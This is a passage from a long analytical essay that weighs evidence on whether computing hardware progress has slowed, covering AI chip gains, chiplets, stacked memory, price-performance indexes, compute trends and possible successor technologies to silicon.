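| Total | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Manufacturing accounts for a 2.5-fold gain, little more than one of the ten doublings, and according to The Next Platform that figure also includes higher clock speeds. Skipping zeros helps only if developers have set two of every four numbers in a model to zero, so many users do not get that gain.

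However, the breakdown probably understates the importance of smaller transistors. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Nvidia could have switched to 8-bit numbers without the extra transistors, because an 8-bit multiplier takes up only about a twelfth of the area of a 32-bit one. But instructions that do more arithmetic need more arithmetic circuits, which take up room on the chip. If most of the 12.5-fold gain depended on that room, smaller transistors contributed directly or indirectly to nearly half of the ten doublings.

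A thousandfold gain per chip is also a smaller gain per dollar, because the H100 is larger and more expensive and uses more power.

A summary of a later Dally lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), gives a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, still about one doubling a year. The lecture adds 4-bit numbers and multi-die packaging to the list of sources. Halving the precision again roughly doubles operations per second, and a second piece of silicon in the package doubles them once more. Those two changes would explain a factor of four in the additional fivefold gain, though the second piece of silicon costs about as much as the first.

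### Chiplets, stacked memory and larger packages

A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, and the largest GPUs are already close to that size. To build larger processors, manufacturers join several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Smaller dies designed for this purpose are called chiplets.

Small dies waste less silicon. If flaws occur at random, with an average of $d$ per unit of area, the share of dies of area $A$ without a flaw is

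$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

Suppose there is one flaw per 10 square centimetres. Then 45 percent of dies measuring 8 square centimetres are flawless, compared with 82 percent of dies measuring 2. Four small dies use 45 percent less silicon per working transistor than one large die. (The real saving is smaller, because manufacturers can sell a flawed large die with its faulty parts switched off.)

This saving happens once. After that, doubling the number of dies in a package doubles the transistors but also the wafer area needed, and the manufacturer has to pay for joining and testing the dies. Designers can save some money by using an older process for SRAM and other parts that no longer shrink much. Chiplets also make design harder, and Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reports that teams need better ways to find problems early.

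Stacked memory addresses a different limit, the speed at which data reaches the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.4 trillion bytes from memory in that time, so it has to do nearly 300 operations with each byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. An AI model that writes text for one user does about one operation per byte, which leaves more than 99 percent of that capacity idle. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so the processor can use each byte it reads for all of them.

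A designer could also give a chip less arithmetic capacity and more memory bandwidth. *RPU* (2026) proposes a processor made of chiplets with a type of HBM that holds less data but is cheaper and uses less energy. Fast connections between chips also help. Wing cites a test in which an Nvidia B200 produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72. These designs get more performance from each transistor but don't make transistors cheaper.

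Manufacturers can also stack processors, but two layers produce twice as much heat over the same area. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) finds that liquid cooling could remove this heat for a limited number of layers. Cost is a bigger obstacle in the paper's model. To match past performance gains over the eight generations after 3 nm, specialized chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much. Spread evenly, that is about 1.7 times the area and 1.8 times the cost per generation. Large buyers may pay for a few such steps, but price-performance improves little if cost rises along with performance.

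### How much is left

Dally's sources other than manufacturing supplied a factor of 400, and they cannot do so again. The number of bits can be halved only twice more from 4, which would give a factor of four if each halving doubled the speed. Overhead takes only 16 percent of the energy in the best matrix instructions, so eliminating it would raise efficiency by less than a fifth. Another doubling from skipped work would bring the total gain to a factor of roughly ten. This crude estimate optimistically assumes that AI models will still work well with one-bit numbers.

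Rounding is already a problem at 4 bits. If the available values are evenly spaced, like whole numbers, rounding can change a number by up to 33 percent. Dally shows that spacing them by a constant ratio reduces the largest error to 9 percent. Designers can also give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the few available values fit that group. A 5 nm test chip that used such scales performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule with little loss of accuracy, about ten times the figure for the H100. But it did so with 4-bit numbers, with inputs that were half zeros, and at a very low voltage, which makes a chip slow. A data centre that ran its chips this way would save energy but need more chips.

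Fuchs and Wentzlaff tested how much specialized chips owe to their design. They used data sheets for 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs to model the performance that a chip's transistors should provide, given its size, process and power. They then divided the actual gains of specialized chips by the gains that the model predicted:

$$\text{gain from design} = \frac{\text{actual gain}}{\text{gain expected from transistors}}$$

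Dedicated Bitcoin chips improved 510-fold in less than four years, but better transistors account for a factor of 307 and design for only 1.7. The earlier move from ordinary processors to dedicated chips had brought a roughly thousandfold gain. In computer games, GPU frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, and design contributed at most a factor of 1.6.

Specialization therefore tends to bring one large gain, when a task first gets its own chip, and smaller gains afterwards. There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the resulting limit the accelerator wall. They write in Computer Architecture Today that tasks suited to specialized chips are the most likely to reach this limit, because designers have usually studied them for years.

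Defenders of the third view can reply that the calculations used in AI can change. Even in the 2019 data, better design had made neural networks run up to six times faster on reprogrammable chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected at most another 3.4-fold gain there, but warned that such a young field was hard to predict. On Nvidia's GPUs, peak AI performance rose 32-fold between the V100 of 2017 and the H100. GPUs and reprogrammable chips are not directly comparable, and a factor of four in the GPU gain came from lower precision and skipping zeros. Still, the limit seems to have been further away for AI than the forecast suggested, partly because designers kept changing what the chips calculated.

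New AI hardware designs also keep appearing. *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware* (Wahl, 2026) reports that a survey by MIT Lincoln Laboratory has grown from 57 AI chips and systems to more than 120, and that five to ten start-ups enter the field each year. This is good evidence that investors expect further gains, but much weaker evidence that the gains will come.

Rapid change in AI also makes very narrow chips risky, because a new method can make them obsolete. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* adds an economic reason to stay flexible. If a share $S$ of the valuable work benefits from more programmable computing, a specialized circuit earns a place on the chip only if its efficiency advantage exceeds

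$$R_c = \frac{1}{1 - S}$$

It has to be twice as efficient as the programmable circuits at a share of 50 percent, and ten times as efficient at 90 percent. This helps explain why GPUs have remained programmable, even though a chip for one fixed model could be more efficient.

Software has similar limits, and its gains are harder to spread. Faster transistors used to speed up almost every program without any work from the programmer, whereas tuning usually helps one program or library at a time. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top* describes future gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and predicts diminishing returns. It describes large system components as more promising, because one improvement can reach many users.

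John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, argued in January 2026 that designers have already taken most of the easy gains from specialized chips. He thinks further progress requires developing new algorithms, AI models, processor designs and manufacturing technology together. By his figures, the peak speed of Google's TPU rose 50-fold from the second generation to the seventh, but its memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. This makes it harder to keep the chip busy, because a program now has to do four times as much work with each byte.

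Koomey is more hopeful about transistors, and argued in October 2026 that engineers can still make logic switches smaller. His condition that firms must also reorganize fits the evidence from AI chips. Moving to 4-bit numbers takes new circuits, new software and models that tolerate the rounding, so a company that controls all three can do it much more easily than separate suppliers can. Merritt, describing the same change from Nvidia's perspective, says engineers once relied on the physics of shrinking but now need new inventions for each processor. Nvidia has managed about one doubling a year this way, but forecasters have no equivalent of Dennard's scaling rules for predicting the size of the next gain.

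## First point of dispute: has computing progress slowed, and by which measure?

Ordinary processors are improving more slowly than they used to by almost every measure. Progress in AI chips has slowed less, if at all, but the record is short and depends on how an analyst counts an operation. It is settled that clock speed stalled around 2005 and that the cost per transistor stopped falling in the 2010s. For the other measures, whether progress has slowed often depends on which chips are in the data.

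### Transistors per chip

MIT released the newest evidence, the MIT Processor Database, on 17 November 2026. Koomey and a colleague, Zachary Schmidt, began collecting data on CPUs about five years earlier, with funding from Sony PlayStation. They later merged their work with Neil Thompson's at MIT. The database also covers GPUs, and Koomey plans to add more types of chip.

Koomey bases his conclusion that Moore's law is slowing on CPUs from 1975 to 2025. For each year he takes the geometric mean of the transistor counts, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic axis, so that a few huge chips cannot dominate the result. His graph compares these yearly averages with two straight lines, one fitted to the whole period and one that doubles every two years. If the fitted line is flatter than the two-year line, CPUs fell short of Moore's pace over the fifty years as a whole, but that doesn't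 prove a slowdown, because they may have fallen short from the start. Proving a slowdown requires evidence that the growth rate of the yearly averages fell over time.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) seems to contradict him. This machine-run analysis, useful only as an illustration, fits a line to the transistor counts of the microprocessors in a Wikipedia table covering 1970 to 2026. The count doubled every 2.12 years over the whole period, every 2.08 years up to 2009 and every 2.44 years after that. If the true pace had never changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the slowdown is not statistically significant.

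This is weak evidence that the pace held. The 95 percent range for the later doubling time runs from 1.96 to 3.24 years, or from 34-fold to 8.5-fold growth in a decade. The trend line also explains only 35 percent of the variation in transistor counts after 2009, compared with 88 percent before. Part of that drop occurs because the later period covers 17 years instead of 39 and so contains less growth to explain. But by then the table also mixes phone chips, GPUs and server processors, and the extra scatter can hide a change in the growth rate.

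Both results can be right, because they describe different sets of chips. Koomey's graph covers only CPUs, while the Wikipedia table includes GPUs and AI accelerators, many of which are much larger. The table also counts some server processors as one chip although they consist of several dies in one package. A doubling time of 2.44 years gives seven doublings from 2009 to 2026. If a typical processor had one die at the start and four at the end, two of those doublings came from putting more dies in each package, and the count per die doubled only every 3.4 years.

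The highest transistor count and the average can grow at different rates. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) plots only the highest transistor count in each year from 1971 to 2021. Suppose the record count doubles every two years for sixteen years, while growing from three times the average to twelve times. The average then doubles only every 2.7 years. A chart of records is therefore a poor guide to what most people buy, though it is a good guide to what the industry can make for its most demanding customers.

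Koomey's comparison is the better test of whether ordinary processors are keeping to Moore's law, because it follows one type of chip. Its results point to a slowdown, but the wide range in the regression suggests that the size of any slowdown is hard to measure.

### Energy efficiency

Koomey's law goes back to *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011). Five years later Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, revised the trend in Electronic Design. Efficiency at full load had doubled every 1.6 years up to 2000, but only about every 2.6 years since then. At those rates, the gain per decade fell from about 76-fold to 14-fold. (Their article gives 100-fold and 16-fold, which correspond to doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years.)

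However, Koomey and Naffziger estimate that most computers run at full load only 1 to 2 percent of the time, so designers can save a lot of electricity by switching off idle parts. In typical use, the efficiency of AMD's notebook computers doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. The efficiency of servers doubled every 2.9 years at full load from 2009 to 2016, but every 1.7 years at the light loads typical of company servers.

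Savings on idle power eventually run out. If a laptop uses 90 percent of its electricity while idle, eliminating that waste makes it ten times as efficient, a little over three doublings. After that, its efficiency improves only as fast as the full-load trend. Electronic Design notes that large cloud companies already keep their servers busy enough to follow this slower trend. AI data centres have even more reason to keep their expensive chips busy.

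The slower trend seems to have continued in AI chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 does 3.2 times as much computing as the A100 of 2020 and uses 700 watts instead of 400, so it is 1.8 times as efficient. The Blackwell Ultra of 2025 does about 3.8 times as much as the H100 at twice the power, if each operation is weighted by the number of bits it handles. Efficiency therefore rose 3.4-fold in five years, doubling every 2.8 years. If a 4-bit operation counts as much as an 8-bit one, the doubling time drops to 1.8 years.

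Hu, Choppali Sudarshan and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonSet*, considered comparisons of peak figures unreliable for this reason and compared GPUs with a general test program instead. On that test, performance per unit of lifetime carbon emissions has fallen since 2018 for Nvidia's flagship desktop GPUs. Most of those emissions come from generating the electricity the chips use. The result fits the idea that recent efficiency gains are concentrated in AI arithmetic, although flagship chips also sacrifice efficiency for speed.

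### Two centuries of price-performance

Nordhaus (2007) compiled the longest record of price-performance in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He estimated what a standard amount of computation cost on 235 devices between 1850 and 2006, starting with clerks who did sums by hand. He spread each machine's purchase price over its working life and added operating costs. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary annual gains.

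| Period | Annual gain in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

These figures differ from Kurzweil's smoothly rising curve. He reported a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, whereas Nordhaus found almost no progress until a sharp break around 1944. Nagy and colleagues could not tell from their data whether growth had accelerated smoothly or jumped once. Nordhaus's estimates fit a jump better, though he warns that his figures for the years before 1945 may contain large errors.

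The slow decade after 1975 shows why it is risky to extrapolate a slowdown. By 1985 the doubling time had lengthened in every decade since the war, and an analyst could reasonably have expected progress to keep slowing, but the next decade was the fastest in the series. Nordhaus left the cause of the slow decade open. A shift from large computers to small ones may explain part of it, since the median machine in his sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s.

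### Did price indexes invent the slowdown?

Official American statistics showed processor prices falling by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimated that they fell by 42 percent a year. At those rates, computing performance that cost $100 would cost $78 after four years on the official index and $11 on theirs.

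Byrne and colleagues trace the gap to a change in Intel's price lists. The official index follows each model separately, so it registers progress only when old models get cheaper. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release. It did the same for about 60 percent of the chips introduced between 2004 and 2009, and for about 20 percent of later ones. Nobody outside Intel knows whether customers paid the list prices, so Byrne and colleagues relied mainly on the prices of new chips when they adjusted for benchmark scores.

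When they instead measured quality by seven technical characteristics, much as Flamm does, they found that prices fell much more slowly after 2004. They attribute this to clock speed, which had stalled while processors kept getting faster in other ways. The disagreement with Flamm is therefore about how to measure chip quality, which cannot be resolved with the price data.

However, even their own figures show performance growth slowing. Benchmark scores rose by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2013, although the last figure includes gains from extra processor cores. The list prices of new chips fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. A chip that is 29 percent faster and 11 percent cheaper gives 45 percent more performance per dollar. At that annual rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.9 years, which is slower than the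 doubling every 1.3 years implied by their 42 percent annual price decline. The two figures need not agree, because the price index values performance by what buyers pay for it.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, carried Nordhaus's approach forward to 2022. They combined four benchmark scores for CPUs with prices at or near release. On average, performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and then every 21 years. (They report base-10 logarithmic rates, so their final figure of 1.4 percent a year is a gain of about 3.3 percent.)

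The last figure exaggerates the slowdown. On one of the four benchmarks, which measures the speed of single tasks with decimal numbers, performance per dollar fell, and Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from scientific computing and AI may have pushed up prices. Chip shortages during the pandemic may have pushed them up further. Without that benchmark, the average doubling time after 2015 is a little under eight years. For integer calculations on many tasks at once, which suit processors with many cores, it is about six years, which is still much longer than before.

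Coyle and Hampton's figures also indicate that the official index missed real progress before 2015, though by less than Byrne and colleagues estimate. After 2015, the average price decline in Coyle and Hampton's series no longer differs significantly from the official one. Faulty price statistics can therefore explain why the slowdown seemed to start so early and look so severe, but they cannot explain the later slowdown. Coyle and Hampton's data lean toward servers, while Byrne and colleagues studied desktop processors, so the sizes of the two estimates are not directly comparable.

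### AI chips and the value of a dollar

GPUs have improved faster than CPUs. Coyle and Hampton found that the 32-bit performance per dollar of GPUs doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. Despite this slowdown in GPUs, the shift toward them softened the slowdown for computing as a whole. Coyle and Hampton had no data on actual use of the two kinds of chip, so they calculated several cases. Combined price-performance after 2015 doubled every 16 years if GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they made up half.

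Epoch AI measures how much computing power buyers of AI chips get for their money. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so halving the precision does not by itself raise the score. It then divides the total for all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. From 2023 to 2025 the result grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

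Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the trend covers only three years and depends on one new generation of chips, it could easily look different after the next. A longer comparison gives it some support. Epoch estimates that the Blackwell-based GB300 delivers 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100 for 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times as much per dollar, which is also one doubling every 1.7 years.

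This rate is more than twice the rate for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs. The two series overlap in time, so an acceleration in AI chips after 2022 cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the difference probably comes from the circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which Epoch's measure includes and a 32-bit measure leaves out. A buyer who trains AI models benefits from those circuits, but one who needs accurate physical simulations may hardly use them.

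Profit margins also affect the figures. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But Epoch prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

### Total computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing faster than any of the other measures, but its growth has also slowed. It grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so its doubling time has lengthened from about five months to nine. Starting the comparison in 2023 makes the slowdown look larger, because companies were rushing to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull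 before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in the data.

The stock of installed chips has grown somewhat faster than sales, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. Its growth will also slow if sales keep to their present trend. For example, if the stock triples in one year from one unit to three, buyers have added two units. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers add five units the next year and 12.5 the year after. The stock grows 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of sales. Retiring old chips would change the numbers slightly but not the pattern.

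Higher spending accounts for more than half of the growth in sales. If computing power per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and the power per dollar 1.49-fold, spending must grow by

$$\frac{2.5}{1.49} \approx 1.7$$

times a year. If spending stopped growing, computing power sold per quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. The two growth rates come from slightly different periods, so the split is approximate.

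Companies have also concentrated this hardware in larger sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, describes machines that contain over 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is good evidence of what companies are willing to build, but it provides little information about how fast chips are improving.

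Peak computing capacity may understate the growth in useful work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same peak computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work running agents. The extra gain may come from software, memory or faster connections as well as from processors, which supports the case that growth can continue through improvements beyond the transistor itself.

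### Which measures each view needs

The table gives doubling times, so a larger number means slower progress. The earlier figure for AI chips comes from comparing the P100 with the H100 using Epoch AI's price-performance estimates.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor, all types | 2.1 years (1970–2009) | 2.4 years (2009–2026) | Unclear overall; Koomey finds slowing in CPUs |
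| CPU benchmark performance | 1.5 years (1990–2000) | 2.7 years (2004–2013) | Slowed |
| Energy efficiency at full load | 1.6 years (to 2000) | 2.6 years (after 2000); 2.8 for AI chips (2020–2025) | Slowed, then roughly steady |
| CPU price-performance | 1.5 years (2000–2005) | About 8 to 21 years (2015–2022) | Slowed sharply |
| GPU price-performance, 32-bit | 2.1 years (2006–2015) | 3.7 years (2015–2022) | Slowed |
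| AI chip price-performance, adjusted for bits | About 1.8 years (2016–2023) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | No slowdown visible |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 5 months (2023) | 9 months (since 2024) | Slowed, but still very fast |

Price-performance is the measure to use in testing Kurzweil's law. None of the recent figures fit the law's strong form, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Nordhaus found a doubling time of about a year between 1985 and 2006, and even AI chips now take 1.7 years. The weak form, in which growth is merely exponential, holds only if AI chips count as the main line of computing. The doubling time for CPU price-performance has been more than three years since 2005, which is too slow for the law unless another technology is taking over.

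The best evidence for the view that computing is running into limits comes from trends in CPU performance, efficiency at full load and transistor cost. But computing in general will follow those trends only if AI chips eventually slow in the same way. That is plausible because AI chips also depend on transistors and electricity, and their energy efficiency already follows the slower trend.

People who expect growth from other sources can accept every slowdown the table shows for ordinary processors. Their view depends on AI chip price-performance continuing to rise and, for large data centres, where power is limited, on efficiency improving too. Total computing power supports their view less than its growth rate suggests, because buyers can keep it rising for a while by spending more.

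## Second point of dispute: will a new technology take over in time?

Kurzweil can accept that silicon transistors are improving more slowly, because he expects a new computing paradigm to replace one that fails. AI chips use the same transistors as ordinary processors, so they are not such a replacement. For his law to hold, a different hardware technology must already work when silicon stalls and then improve quickly.

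### The record of past transitions

Kurzweil counts five paradigms, so there are four transitions between them. The first, from census tabulators to relay machines, is hard to date because relays are themselves electromechanical switches. In the other three, the old and new technologies overlapped for years.

| Transition | Early computer with the new technology | Old technology leaves new designs | Overlap |
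|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1939 | After 1955 | Over 15 years |
| Vacuum tubes to separate transistors | 1953 | About 1960 | 7 years |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | 1961 | 1970s | About 10 years or more |

Vacuum tubes switch in microseconds and relays take milliseconds, but Konrad Zuse delivered a new relay computer, the Z5, in 1953 because tubes were still too unreliable. It ran at about 40 cycles per second and used 5,000 watts. A year later Bell Labs built TRADIC, a computer with about 700 transistors that ran at a million cycles per second on less than 100 watts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. IBM announced a transistor-based successor to its last large scientific tube computer in late 1958, according to the museum's *IBM Catches Up*.

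The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, military and aerospace buyers wanted them anyway because they were small and used little power. A 1961 demonstration computer used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other parts. IBM's System/360 of 1964 still used separate transistors, mounted on small modules.

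Each successor worked and had buyers years before the old technology disappeared. This supports half of Kurzweil's claim, but there is less evidence for the other half, that a stall makes the successor arrive sooner, because transistors and chips found their first buyers while manufacturers were still selling machines that used the older technology. None of these cases shows what happens when the old technology stalls and no successor is ready.

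A later change, within integrated circuits, fits his account better. The fastest mainframes of the 1980s used emitter-coupled logic, which is fast but draws current constantly. By 1990 the leading models from IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi all relied on water cooling, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. IBM then switched to CMOS, which was cheaper and cooler but slower. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that IBM's planned CMOS processor was only about 70 percent as fast as a mainframe from 1982. IBM accepted this because CMOS was doubling in speed every two years and the company could combine up to 192 of the chips in one system. A successor can therefore start out slower than the technology it replaces if it improves faster.

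Other companies bet against CMOS because they feared it would stop shrinking once its features reached the wavelength of visible light. Sun, MIPS and several others tried to build ECL processors in the 1980s and 1990s, and some firms tried gallium arsenide, in which electrons move about three times as easily as in silicon. Almost none of them released a product, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, because CMOS kept improving.

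These failures don't appear in Kurzweil's list, which contains only the technologies that succeeded. Even taken at face value, four successes are weak evidence that a fifth will follow. If each transition had only a 47 percent chance of happening on time, four in a row would still occur about once in twenty tries. The record is therefore compatible with anything from roughly even odds to near certainty for the fifth. The incumbent industry is also much larger now. Relays and tubes belonged to small industries, whereas a new technology today has to displace far more expensive factories, along with all the software and design tools built for silicon.

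Silicon has become easier for a new technology to overtake because it is improving more slowly. When silicon's price-performance doubled every two years, a technology that took ten years to develop had to beat chips with 32 times the price-performance of those on sale when the work began. At the 3.4-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for CPUs between 2005 and 2015, that figure falls to about 8 times.

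### Candidates for general computing

**Vertically stacked transistors** are the closest to production. CMOS logic uses transistors in pairs, one that conducts with electrons and one that conducts with holes (missing electrons that behave like positive charges). Today the two sit side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other, as ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology* explains.

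IBM makes its version, the nanostack, by bonding two wafers with a very thin insulator between them. It staggers the upper and lower transistors instead of aligning them, and can use a different channel material for each layer, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* argues that staggering makes the circuit smaller in practice, although aligned transistors should in theory take less room.

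In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced a chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the 2 nm chip it unveiled in 2021. The company demonstrated a working inverter, the simplest logic gate, and projects either 50 percent more performance or 70 percent more energy efficiency than the 2021 chip. Density therefore took about five years to double between IBM's prototypes. If the projection holds, efficiency is doubling every six and a half years, compared with the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues reported for the period since 2000.

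IBM says the nanostack could enter production in five years at the earliest. But its roadmap puts two nodes, 1.4 nm and 1 nm, between today's 2 nm and the nanostack's 0.7 nm. Three new nodes in five years would mean one every 20 months, faster than the industry's best sustained pace of one every two years. The date is optimistic unless manufacturers skip a node.

To stack transistors in layers, manufacturers must align and bond the wafers very precisely, connect the layers reliably and control the heat during fabrication, according to Jon Peddie Research's *IBM pushes chips below 1 nm*. Heat is a problem because making the upper layer can damage the finished one below. Kowal (2026) reports in *Rewolucja w projektowaniu procesorów. Trójwymiarowe układy dadzą prawu Moore'a drugie życie* that a University of Illinois team has a process that stays cool enough to avoid this damage and builds each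 new layer of silicon transistors directly on the same chip.

Stacking raises density without necessarily lowering cost, because each layer needs its own processing. If a second layer doubles both the number of transistors and the cost of the wafer, the cost per transistor stays the same. If each layer also has a yield of 90 percent and both must work, the yield falls to 81 percent and each working transistor costs 11 percent more than in a single-layer chip.

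There is a limit to the gain in speed as well. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, applies a result about the time signals need to travel. In $t$ steps a signal can cover a distance proportional to $t$, so in $d$ dimensions at most about $t^d$ processing units can contribute to an answer. Each performs at most $t$ operations, so a calculation of $T$ operations needs

$$T \lesssim t^{\,d+1}, \qquad t \gtrsim T^{1/(d+1)}$$

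A trillion operations take at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. The number of layers must grow with the size of the problem to achieve this tenfold gain, so stacking only two or three layers doesn't change how the time grows.

**Carbon nanotubes** were Kurzweil's favourite for the next paradigm. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. Electrons move through it very easily, so a nanotube transistor can carry more current at a lower voltage. In 2019, MIT researchers built a nanotube processor that ran a program that printed "Hello, World" (Fanatical Futurist, *World's most advanced nanotube computer keeps Moore's Law alive for now*, 2019). Nanotubes tend to clump together, so the researchers had to coat the wafer in a polymer and wash the clumps off in stages. A competitive processor would need billions of good transistors.

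IBM had once hoped to replace silicon with nanotubes by 2020. The transition is also slower than the move to transistors in the 1950s. All new computer designs used transistors seven years after the first transistor computer, whereas the newest processes from TSMC and Intel still use silicon seven years after MIT's nanotube processor.

**Two-dimensional materials** are crystals one or a few atoms thick. A transistor's gate can control such a thin channel even when it is very short, which addresses the leakage that limits silicon. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 transistors made of one such material, molybdenum disulfide. Graphene, a single layer of carbon, can combine logic and memory in one device. Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation* describes a 2024 experiment that did this by placing graphene between two proton-conducting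 layers. As with nanotubes, the main obstacle is making billions of nearly identical devices at a price that competes with silicon.

**Superconducting logic** can represent a bit by the direction of a current that circulates without resistance. It is fast and uses little energy per operation, but common designs work only at about 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. A refrigerator that removes heat $Q$ from a cold chip at temperature $T_c$ and releases it into a room at $T_h$ must itself use energy, so the total is at least

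$$E_{\text{total}} = Q\,\frac{T_h}{T_c} = Q\cdot\frac{300}{4} = 75\,Q$$

Real refrigerators need hundreds of watts for each watt of heat they remove, according to Perkowitz. A superconducting chip must therefore use several hundred times less energy than a silicon chip just to match its total energy use. Cooling does not avoid Landauer's limit, either. The minimum heat from erasing a bit is 75 times smaller at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but even with a perfect refrigerator, removing that heat raises the total energy use by a factor of 75, which cancels the saving.

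**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its output does not always determine its inputs. The Toffoli gate keeps all three of its bits. Two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the other two are both 1. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such reversible steps can perform any computation. By 2014, researchers had demonstrated reversible superconducting circuits that dissipated less than Landauer's minimum, but Markov found that they did not scale.

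In ordinary electronics, the savings come mainly from returning a circuit's charge to the power supply instead of turning it into heat. That requires gradual switching. If a wire and gate have resistance $R$ and capacitance $C$, charging them smoothly over a long time $\tau$ loses about

$$E_{\text{lost}} \approx \frac{RC}{\tau}\,CV^2$$

In reversible computing, halving the energy loss doubles the time a computation takes. For AI chips, that is not worthwhile at today's prices. Two H100s running this way at half speed would do the work of one on half the energy, but the chips and five years of electricity would cost $61,500 instead of $33,000. Reversible computing saves money only when chips become very cheap or power very scarce.

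### Candidates for particular problems

**Optical computing** uses light instead of current. Light can carry a lot of data at once without the resistive heat that current produces in a wire, and optical circuits can multiply numbers by splitting and combining beams. But photons are hard to store, and they make poor switches because two beams normally pass through each other without interacting. Optical parts are also large because the infrared light in a silicon circuit has a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, roughly eight times the distance between transistor gates in TSMC's 3 nm process. The technology has done best in communication. In 2013, Intel showed a silicon optical link that carried 100 gigabits per second between chips. Optics could therefore speed up matrix arithmetic and data transfer, but would do little for a program full of branching decisions.

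**Quantum computing** offers enormous gains on a few problems. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a quantum algorithm makes the paths that lead to wrong answers cancel out. This works only for problems with the right structure, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Markov notes that quantum computers are no faster at sorting. Even a useful quantum step may not speed up a program much if the rest of it runs at ordinary speed.

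The main obstacle to quantum computing is that qubits make errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable "logical" qubit. Google showed in 2024 that adding physical qubits can lower the error rate of a stored logical qubit, as the theory requires. Progress has been slower than expected. A 2004 roadmap forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012, but IBM announced a machine of that size in 2017.

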